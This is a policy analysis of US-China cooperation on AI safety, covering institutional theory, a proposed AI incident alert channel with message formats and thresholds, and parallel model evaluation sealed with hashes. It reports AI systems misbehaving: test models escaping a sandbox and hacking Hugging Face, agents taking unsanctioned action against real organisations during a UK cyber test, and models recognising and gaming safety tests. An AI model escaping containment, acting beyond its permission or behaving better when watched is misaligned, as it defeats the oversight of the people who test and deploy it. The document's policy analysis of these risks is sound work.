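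Keohane's theory fits Iran badly because it applies to governments that have something to gain together. He counted the supply of information among an institution's main benefits, but Iran feared giving away information about its uranium. The theory applies better to the weak links between the American and Chinese militaries. Keohane argued that a government whose officials cannot talk frankly with their foreign counterparts will struggle to convince others that it means what it agrees to. He also warned that explanations like his usually come after the fact, and that an institution may perform a useful function and still exist for some other reason.

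Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, were more suspicious of shared systems. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new users join where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch its rivals (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could do both through the international bank messaging system. The United States could also use the internet to watch, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

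This explains why a neutral registry in Amsterdam had to wait for a Dutch ministry to tell it whom it could serve. The registry makes a poor chokepoint because it carries no traffic. The American order of November 2026 against the carrier RETN goes further than the limits Farrell and Newman described, although it targets one company rather than a country. Their theory explains little about a telephone line between two capitals, because such a line has no hub.

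Farrell and Newman also add a condition to the argument that dependence keeps institutions running. Earlier writers, including Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence between states in a network to be mostly mutual. Farrell and Newman expect it to be lopsided, so that the stronger side can use it as a weapon. The cases support both views. The space station and the cod quotas lasted while each side could hurt itself by leaving, but a sanctioned company that needs an Amsterdam registry has no similar leverage over the Dutch government.

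Realism, the school that explains world politics by the struggle for power, is the most pessimistic about institutions. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued that strong states create institutions to serve themselves and that these institutions have almost no effect of their own. He wrote that rivals can still make deals if the terms roughly match the balance of power and neither side fears being cheated. But each side worries that the other will gain more, especially in military matters, where cheating might bring a decisive advantage.

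Europe's two major river commissions fit this view. The Danube commission never recovered from the Second World War, because the Soviet Union controlled most of the votes in 1948 and replaced it with a body that excluded the Western powers. The Rhine remained under Western control, and its commission still operates. More recently, China mostly restored its suspended talks with the United States after the two presidents met, regardless of how dangerous the situation at sea was.

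Realism explains Argentina's behaviour less well, since Argentina ratified a fishing convention alongside Britain in the middle of a war it was losing. Debre and Dijkstra's study is also evidence against realism, because neither wars between members nor differences in power explained which organisations died. Realist explanations can also be circular, because if a body lasts, a realist can always say that the great powers must have wanted it to. Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer, pointed out that American policymakers after the Second World War wanted institutions such as the United Nations and NATO as well as power, so even knowing what great powers want does not settle the argument.

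Each theory best explains a different part of the record. Keohane's explains why so many of these bodies still exist in law, since keeping them takes little effort. Realism better explains whether they are used in a crisis, because top officials decide whether to take a call. How much the parties would lose by stopping has been the best predictor of whether routine work continues, which favours the mutual dependence theory as long as each side relies on the other.

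### What these cases cannot settle

With so few cases, a single new failure could change the ranking. If Russia left the space station during a crisis, the case for mutual dependence would lose one of its best examples. Several features also appear together. Bodies that governments need get regular meetings, narrow technical rules and exemptions from sanctions, so these features may result from a government's interest in a body rather than cause its survival.

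Age also makes it harder to attribute survival to design. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 percent of organisations less than ten years old died, compared with 27 percent of all organisations, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. The Antarctic Treaty had been in force for two decades when Britain and Argentina went to war, and an identical treaty signed in 1981 might have been less likely to survive.

The statistical studies cannot fill these gaps because they cover a different kind of body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent staff, which leaves out every hotline between two capitals. The only feature Debre and Dijkstra found to protect organisations from death was a large secretariat, whose staff can look for new tasks and defend the organisation. A warning line has a few duty officers on each side, who work for their own governments.

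None of the cases involved two nearly equal rivals sharing the technology they were racing to develop. The Cold War comes closest, because the superpowers were racing to build nuclear weapons. But a launch notice gives a date and two areas on a map, and reveals little about how the missile works. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories came closer to the technology itself, but it left out warhead designs, the United States was well ahead, and it lasted only five years. A government that reported an AI incident might have to explain what its model had done and how, which could show a rival how capable the model was. It might also have to get that explanation from a private company with competitors in the other country.

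## An AI incident channel built to work in a crisis

The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could help either government work out whether damage to its networks by an AI system is accidental or an attack. Either side could also use the channel to ask the other for help in stopping the damage.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the hack involved a swarm of 700 agents. If the agents had broken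 into a Chinese company instead, its defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and a trail leading back to a top American laboratory, and only OpenAI could have told them that nobody had ordered the attack.

Help may also have to come from abroad. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model for defence because safeguards had stopped it from using closed American ones (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His team could get that model without asking any government, but only the Chinese authorities could quickly disconnect a server in China.

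*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding when people lose control of an AI system, treats accidents and hostile acts separately but acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell them apart. It also says that agents running on many machines would almost certainly spread across borders.

Some serious harms do not need a crisis channel. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images of people an hour at the peak. Nobody could have mistaken this for a Chinese or American attack, and regulators could deal with the company in the ordinary way.

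### Proposals for a channel

A few weeks after the Geneva talks, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested a dedicated line for AI incidents, or an agreement to discuss them on existing lines. One of Ruhl's models was a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. He also wanted each government to announce major AI training runs and new military AI systems. That would be harder to sustain, because each government would be telling its rival about its progress even when nothing had gone wrong.

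The most detailed public proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It recommends a voluntary channel between the two countries, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts, with no accusations or wider disputes about AI. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, puts incident alerts inside a standing dialogue in which the two countries would also agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue is modelled on the maritime safety talks between the two militaries, which China suspended in 2022. Reviews are valuable, as the American and Soviet navies found, but the alerts should be able to continue when the meetings stop.

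The Institute for Security and Technology runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient communications system that would help prevent conflicts or keep them from escalating. An AI incident channel would also need to be resilient, because if it relied on the internet, an AI agent that disrupted the internet could cut it off.

People who disagree about AI treaties can still support an AI incident channel. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a channel would require only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against any enforceable limits on American developers but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain anyone. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent similarly presented the idea to Chinese officials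 in September as a way to communicate, not a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for a global alert system. Such a system could warn more victims than a channel between two governments, but it would also give more governments a chance to block or politicise it. Two governments can start sooner and let others join later.

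### What to send

The rules should list the events that require an alert, so that nobody has to settle whether "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. Four kinds of event justify one:

- An AI agent has escaped its developer's control and has reached networks in the other country, or probably will.
- Somebody has stolen the weights of an advanced model, the numbers that allow anyone who has them to run it.
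- An AI system has given someone real help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- An AI system of unknown origin is disrupting hospitals, electricity, water or similar services.

The sender can report any of these without knowing who is responsible or waiting until people are hurt. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a government must report even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies that rule to weapons assistance, stolen weights and loss of control, because the time to intervene is short and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. The list could still fail if officials argue about what counts as "advanced" or "real help". Reports of a malfunctioning military drone should go through the existing defence links, as Godek and Elmgren suggest, to keep the two militaries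 out of the civilian channel.

The messages should have a fixed format, like the missile launch notices between the United States and Russia. The fields would cover:

- a reference number and the time of the event
- the kind of event, from the list above
- the services and places affected
- the addresses and file identifiers that defenders need to block the system
- whether the system is still spreading, and what the sender has done to stop it
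- whether the sender believes the event was an accident, an attack by a third party, or of unknown origin
- what the sender is asking for, if anything

An officer under pressure may always choose "unknown" because it is the safest answer. The addresses and file identifiers would still be useful, since the other side can check them.

The rules should also list what the desks must never send, including model weights, training methods, prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, intelligence sources and accusations. The missile launch notices are similarly sparse, which probably helped them survive Russia's suspension of New START. But the list could exclude information the other side needs. For example, OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program. Other users needed to know about the flaw, but a message describing it would also have shown a rival how to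 attack them. In such a case, the sender should report the flaw to the program's maker and use the channel only to tell the other government that a fix is coming.

### How strict should the triggers be?

Whoever decides which incidents fit the list will make mistakes, and even a fairly accurate rule can send mostly false alerts when serious incidents are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that one country records 400 AI incidents a year and that four of them are serious enough for an alert. A rule that passes 90 percent of the serious incidents and 5 percent of the rest would send an average of 3.6 serious alerts and 19.8 false ones a year, so only about 15 percent of the alerts would be serious.

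| Rule | Messages a year | Share that are serious | Serious incidents missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: passes 90% of serious, 5% of the rest | 23.4 | 15% | 0.4 |
| Middle: passes 75% of serious, 1% of the rest | 7.0 | 43% | 1.0 |
| Strict: passes 50% of serious, 0.5% of the rest | 4.0 | 50% | 2.0 |

The strict rule spares the other side about 19 messages a year but misses half of the serious incidents. It is a poor choice for a duty desk, because 23 messages a year is only one every 16 days, and the nuclear risk centres have handled far more. A minister who received 20 false alarms a year, however, would have good reason to stop listening.

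Checking incidents in two stages would solve most of this problem. The desks would exchange messages under the loose rule, ask each other questions, and alert their leaders only if the incident still looked serious. If the second check passes 90 percent of the serious incidents and 10 percent of the others, the leaders would hear of about five incidents a year, 62 percent of them serious. They would miss about 0.8 serious incidents a year, compared with two under the strict rule. These figures assume that the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first, which is optimistic if the same officials do both.

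Existing definitions set very different thresholds. The undated proposal *Incident reporting* would require governments to report any incident that costs more than $200,000. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Broad definitions can also include things that are not incidents. In May 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor of AI incidents in the news classed an article about possible US-China talks as an AI "hazard" because it discussed future risks (OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026)).

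Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented cases. Of these, five warranted an international response, two warranted a lesser alert, and three were excluded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events where AI was clearly a cause, which are the events a crisis channel is for.

### The laws that could feed it

A desk can only pass on what it hears about, and private companies will hold most of the evidence. Several laws already require companies to report incidents, but most of those laws would be too slow or apply too late.

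| Rule | What companies must report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", with no set period |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including some thefts of weights and losses of control | Set by state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | About 72 hours |
| Chinese frameworks | Serious incidents | Rapidly |

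Seventy-two hours is a long time in a cyber emergency. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives the timing for New York and China, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the European duty has no fixed period.

The harm thresholds are a bigger problem. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's definition also requires harm in most cases. A company that has just lost a model does not know what the thieves will do with it, so by the time it has a legal duty to report, the warning may be useless. Each government would need to require its companies to report the four kinds of event immediately, and only to its own desk.

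Companies may hesitate to report incidents that make them look guilty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. American and Chinese companies would need at least the same promise.

China included AI security incidents in its 2025 national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new threats. Chinese companies may tell their government a good deal in private, but if the American desk sent most of the alerts, critics in Congress would soon call the channel a gift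 to China.

Some AI incidents don't appear in any developer's records. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado give the example of state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected. So hospitals and cybersecurity agencies should also be able to contact the desk.

### Who answers, and how quickly

Each country should have one desk staffed day and night, as the nuclear risk centres are. Elmgren and Koh suggest putting the American desk in the State Department, which already hosts the country's nuclear centre, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the Chinese desk, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. These placements would keep the daily work away from the trade negotiators who now run the AI dialogue, and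 from the military, whose links China tends to cut first. The desk could fail, as American calls did in 2001, if the officers on duty have no authority to say anything, so the two governments should authorise the standard messages in advance.

Companies need a fast way to reach their own country's desk. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher, told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement was a gap in the American proposal. The United States set up CRITIC in 1959 to carry urgent warnings from its agencies to the president and other top officials. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar system for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, which contractors could also use.

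An officer should confirm each message within 15 minutes and send a first reply within two hours, even if it says only that an investigation has begun. Staff at the nuclear centres already keep a similar pace, answering a test message every two hours. The telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries allows 48 hours or more to respond, which is too slow. An officer could meet every deadline with empty replies, but the sender would at least know that the warning had arrived.

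The AI desks should exchange test messages every two hours too, but the military link's failure in 2023 showed that such tests check only the equipment. Each desk should therefore also have to answer, twice a year and without warning, an awkward question about an imaginary incident, with no time to consult a minister. A government that fails these drills will learn of the problem before a crisis.

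If a message gets no confirmation within an hour, the sender should be able to send it through a third country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, whose staff would deliver it to the other government's embassy and record the time. The IAEA does similar work between Russia and Ukraine when it arranges repairs at Zaporizhzhia. A relay adds delay. It also gives a third country a view of the crisis, so the text should be encrypted so that the relay's staff could see only that a message exists. The relay should also have a connection that does not depend on the public internet.

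### Keeping the channel legal and separate

In a Taiwan crisis, the United States would probably impose sanctions on Chinese companies and agencies within days. An engineer at an American laboratory might then need a lawyer's approval to help a Chinese official block a runaway AI agent. Both governments should write a standing exemption for incident messages now, covering their officials and the companies that supply the information. China's exemption would need to cover its rules on state secrets and on sending data abroad. The United States made a similar exemption for the space station in 2022.

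Exemptions can fail when people are too frightened to use them, as some NASA officials were under the Wolf Amendment. The exemption should therefore name the desks and types of message it covers, so that a company lawyer can read it in a minute.

The rule against linkage should be in a short agreement separate from the AI dialogue and the trade talks, just as the agreement on launch notices was separate from New START. The new agreement should say that suspending any other talks does not suspend the channel. Like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, it should also prevent cooperation from being used against anyone. Sending an alert would not count as admitting fault, and answering one would not count as accepting the sender's account. A Chinese official could then confirm an American message without seeming to forgive anything.

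This is probably the weakest part of the design, because a written rule did not protect the Arctic Council and a warning line does little to make the two sides depend on each other. Elmgren and Koh rely more on how the two sides see the risk, since a government that expects to need the warnings has less reason to use them as leverage.

### A blockade and a failure in the hospitals

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and the United States sends warships. Trade talks have collapsed and China has cancelled its military meetings. On the third night, an AI agent begins to disrupt hospitals in California. This scenario is invented, including the times.

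| Time | What happens | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Laboratory and booking systems fail at 30 hospitals. Investigators find an agent copying itself between servers, 14 of them in China. | None |
| 00:40 | Some officials in Washington suspect a Chinese attack. | The American desk reports the disruption, gives the origin as unknown, lists the 14 servers and asks China to disconnect them. |
| 00:50 | Chinese officers check whether anyone else has reported the agent. | The Chinese desk confirms receipt. |
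| 02:30 | Hospitals in Guangzhou report the same fault. | The Chinese desk replies that it is investigating. |
| 03:30 | Chinese investigators find nine of the agent's servers in the United States. | The Chinese desk sends its own alert and lists them. |
| 06:00 | Both governments disconnect the servers, and the agent slows down. | Each desk confirms what it has done. |
| 12:00 | Nobody knows who released the agent. | The desks compare file identifiers, which match. |

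By 03:30, leaders in both capitals know through the channel that the other country's hospitals are failing too. They still do not know the cause, and the shared failures do not prove either government innocent, because a weapon can spread beyond its target. But they weaken the argument for retaliating that night, while the warships are close together.

Now suppose the Chinese desk has orders not to answer. At 01:40 the American desk sends the same message through Singapore, whose staff deliver it to the Chinese embassy half an hour later, but no reply comes. China might still disconnect the servers quietly, because its own hospitals are in danger, and American investigators would see them go offline. But Washington would not learn about Guangzhou, and the officials who wanted to strike back would have a stronger case.

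The American side could also fail by never sending the first message. Some of the closed hospitals might treat sailors from the naval base in San Diego, and the Pentagon might not want China to know about the closures.

### Deception, exposure and silence

A government that launched the agent could use the channel to call it an accident and gain time. The format limits how much time it could gain, because the receiving side can test within hours whether the addresses and file identifiers are useful, and the rules would not require it to lower its defences while it checked. A lie could still delay a response during the worst few hours, so leaders should treat a claim about intent as the least reliable part of any message.

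An alert can also expose weaknesses, as Iran feared inspections would. This worry is overstated when an agent is already inside both countries' networks, since each side can see much of the damage for itself. It is more reasonable when a model has been stolen but has not yet done any harm. The other government would learn from a report that the model exists, that its developer's security failed, and perhaps that the thieves are worth finding. A Chinese company would have another reason to stay quiet, because an honest report might become evidence in an accusation like the one in September 2026, when three American government agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models. The two governments could promise not to use alerts in sanctions or prosecutions, but each would have to trust the other to keep the promise. Thefts of weights are therefore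 likely to be the last kind of event that either side reports.

The most serious objection is that nobody will answer the channel in a crisis. Harjani doubts that the two sides would use it effectively, and the American calls that went unanswered in 1999, 2001 and 2023 support that doubt. But the military link has also worked. Ruhl notes that the Pentagon reportedly used it in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. In that case nobody had died, and China wanted reassurance as much as the United States wanted to give it.

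The channel has the best chance of working when a runaway agent threatens both countries, a situation closer to 2020 than to the embassy bombing. If an American system killed patients in Chinese hospitals, China's leaders would probably refuse calls for days, as they did after the bombing. Written alerts that a duty officer can confirm without involving a minister would then be more useful than a telephone.

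A channel that goes unanswered could make things worse. Officials who have seen the Chinese desk answer every two hours for a year would probably take a sudden silence as a sign of guilt, whereas without a channel they would read little into it. The agreement can state that silence proves nothing, but a president's advisers are unlikely to believe that during a blockade. The desks should therefore keep exchanging automatic test messages even when their governments forbid them to say anything else, so that each side can at least tell a political refusal from a broken line.

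## Joint AI evaluation under political pressure

Joint evaluation, the shared testing of AI models, aims to find dangerous abilities and faults earlier than an incident channel, which deals with systems that have already gone wrong. Testers can miss a month without much harm, unlike the officers on an alert line. But testers have to study the technology that the two countries are racing to develop, which exposes them to the kind of suspicion that ended the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999.

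### Who tests AI models

The American testing body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and has renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In October 2026 its partner, the company Scale AI, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures "uplift", or how much a model could help a novice make something harmful. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

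Only some American methods are public. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, has been open for comment since 24 November. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document or its metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

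China spreads this work over several institutions. In February 2025 some of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to deal with foreign counterparts. A think tank under the industry ministry got 17 companies to sign safety commitments in 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-copying. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but most crossed a lower warning line for their ability to persuade people. American and British testers study many of the same dangers, so they and their Chinese counterparts would have results to compare.

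The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government testing bodies, began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). China is not a member.

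The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same open model, Llama 3.1, on public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The network reported that the testers met weekly and recorded their settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers, to see how these affected the scores. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the second test, which checked whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third looked at how AI agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The published lists of participants for the second and third tests include every member except the United States.

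Governments can also test a rival's models without its help. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days after its release, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models completed full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once testers had given it access.

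### What a rival could gain

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal secrets in other fields, such as the weak points of a power grid.
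- It could give the rival a chance for sabotage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They judged verification research and shared protocols to be easier for rivals than the other areas of work. Verification research develops ways to check a claim about an AI system without taking the claimant's word for it. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. They considered shared infrastructure and joint evaluation harder but did not advise against either.

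Evaluation is harder partly because testers use techniques, called elicitation, to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a technique may help a rival improve its models. Joint tests can also require access to the other side's models and computers, which creates an opening for sabotage.

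RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests starting with less technical topics, such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" beyond which a model's abilities become a serious concern. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

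RAND's main precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and earlier contact between experts made this easier. The lack of such contact was an obstacle when American officials considered sharing it with China and Pakistan. They also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. China has made a similar complaint about safety rules at sea, comparing them to seat belts for reckless drivers.

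RAND's advice is sensible for a first year of talks, because experts would get to know each other and neither side would give away much. But two governments that had agreed on a red line would still need tests to find out whether a model had crossed it. Talks about principles are also easy to abandon, because a government that walks out loses very little, as the Arctic Council's members found in 2022.

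### Four ways to work together

The two countries could cooperate on evaluation in at least four ways, which differ in how much they expose and how well they would withstand a break in contact.

| Model | What it could expose | Legal obstacles | What remains if contact ends overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Test designs and elicitation techniques | Few for published methods, but secrecy and export rules may cover others | Everything already exchanged |
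| Parallel testing | Failure rates, and perhaps kinds of failure | Chinese rules on state secrets and sending data abroad, and American sanctions if they cover the partner | The protocol, past results and each side's own testing |
| Third-country laboratory | Models, to the laboratory's staff and perhaps its host government | The host's law and American chip controls | Staff and equipment, but perhaps no models |
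| Access to each other's models | Abilities and weaknesses in detail | Export controls | Notes, and copies of any open models |

An exchange of methods is the easiest form of cooperation to start, and Scott Bessent already expects one. The two sides could discuss documents like the network's first guide for evaluators, from July 2026, because it is public. But neither government would learn anything about the other's models from such an exchange.

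Parallel testing would give them that information. Each side would test its own models by an agreed protocol and exchange only the results, so no foreigner would enter a laboratory or handle a model. If contact ended, both could keep using the protocol and compare results later. Norwegian and Russian marine scientists similarly kept using the methods of the international body that had suspended the Russians.

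A laboratory in a third country could run the same tests on both countries' models. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it belongs to the network and has helped lead its joint tests. But the American chip rules of November 2026 also require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres using such chips also need a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. A few weeks of testing might not count as significant, but the laboratory would need a ruling from Washington before it could run a Chinese company's model, so it would depend on one government, as the internet registry in Amsterdam did.

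The host would also be responsible for accidents. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. If an American model did this to a Chinese company from a laboratory in Singapore during a crisis over Taiwan, the test could make the crisis worse.

Letting rival countries test each other's models would reveal more than any other form of joint evaluation, but it is also the form a government could end fastest. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A Chinese tester with an account would have lost access that day, as users in allied countries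 did. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain partners, but only for one model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously treated remote access to software as outside its export rules.

Mutual access would also benefit China more than the United States, because American testers can already download many leading Chinese models, while the best American models are closed. The United States therefore has little reason to offer it.

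### Two models and 500 prompts

Suppose the two governments choose parallel testing and agree on 500 prompts that a model should refuse. The American testers record 10 failures with an American model, a rate of 2 percent. The Chinese testers record 20 failures with a Chinese model, or 4 percent. A newspaper could report that the Chinese model is twice as dangerous.

Chance could easily explain a gap of this size. The standard error is a measure of how much a result would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar prompts. For the gap between the two rates, it is:

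√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0108

The standard error is about 1.08 percentage points, so the 2-point gap is 1.86 standard errors. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real.

With 580 prompts per side, measured rates of 2 and 4 percent would be exactly two standard errors apart. That is still too few prompts, because measured rates vary around the true ones. If the true rates were 2 and 4 percent, a test of that size would show a clear gap only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of showing one, each side would need about 1,150 prompts.

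They could also argue over the formula. The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models received the same prompts. Suppose both models failed five of the same prompts. Then the Chinese model alone failed 15 and the American model alone failed five. The usual method for matched pairs uses only these 20 prompts and gives a gap of 10 / √20, or about 2.2 standard errors. With the same data, an American official could use this method to declare the Chinese model worse, and a Chinese official could use the other to say that the test had found no difference. The governments should therefore choose the method before anybody runs a prompt.

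The matched method requires someone to know which prompts each model failed, not just the two failure rates. A statistician in a third country could do the calculation and return only the answer. This would be much less work than running a laboratory and would require no advanced chips.

The protocol has to fix several other things too:

- **The number of attempts.** If a model fails 2 percent of the time on a single attempt, and each attempt is independent, it will fail at least once on about 18 percent of the prompts when testers try each one ten times.
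- **The meaning of failure.** If five of the 20 Chinese failures were borderline and other graders passed them, the gap would fall from two points to one.
- **When to stop.** Testers who can stop whenever they like may stop when the result looks good.
- **What happens in a dispute.** A panel from a third country could grade a random sample of the answers again without knowing which model wrote them. If the panel cannot settle the matter, both sides could agree in advance to report no finding.

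Before the real test, both sides could run the prompts on one open model, as the American, British and Singaporean testers did in 2024. If their results differed by more than chance would explain, they would know their methods differed, because the model was the same.

### Sealing the results

Even with a good protocol, one side could wait for the other's results and then adjust its own. A Chinese official who saw an American result of 2 percent might be tempted to report the same figure. Both sides can prevent this by sealing their results before exchanging them.

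The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who has the file can calculate the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so changing even one digit of the results would change the hash. If the file contained only the number of failures in a test of 500 prompts, a rival could calculate the hash for all 501 possible values, from 0 to 500, and see which one matched. To prevent this, each side adds a long random number to its file before sealing it.

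The two sides could seal the models and the prompts as well, in this order:

1. Each side sends a hash of the model it will test, and of the 250 prompts it has written.
2. Once both sets of hashes have arrived, they exchange the prompts.
3. Each side tests its model within 24 hours and sends a hash of the results.
4. Once both of these have arrived, they exchange the results and check them against the hashes.

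Because they seal the models first, neither side can retrain its model after seeing the other's prompts without breaking the seal. If contact ends after the third step, each side still has the other's hash, so they could open the files a year later and check that nobody had edited them.

A seal cannot show that the results were true when the government sealed them. A government could invent its figures or test a safer model than the one its companies sell. Outsiders can catch a substituted model if the company has published the real one, because they can calculate its hash and run the prompts again. This would be easier with Chinese models, since more of them are open. For a closed American model, China would have to take the developer's word or ask for an inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on audits whose results outsiders can verify, but nobody has a finished method that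 rivals would trust.

### Could a rival learn to build better models, or to hide faults?

Critics of cooperation are right that developers can also use some tests to train models. RAND's example is a test of hacking ability, which a developer could use to train a model to hack. Even a test that is useless for training lets a developer measure progress.

The two sides can avoid much of this by jointly testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, and leaving tests of what the models can do to each country's own institute. A list of requests that a model should refuse reveals little about how to carry them out. Each side would also keep its best elicitation techniques to itself and use only a few agreed ones. The test would then understate the danger, because real attackers would try harder. But without that limit, the side with the more skilful testers would find more failures and look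 worse, which would reward careless testing.

Hiding faults is a harder problem. Developers can train a model to pass any test they have seen. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the makers of DualChem kept its questions away from models for this reason. Exchanging the prompts at the last moment would also help, but each set would work only once.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Chow's comparison implies that the same could be true of American models. Passing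 a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although failing one is still good evidence of a fault. The two governments would do better to use parallel tests to find faults that both countries' models share than to certify any model.

### Could results guide sanctions or attacks?

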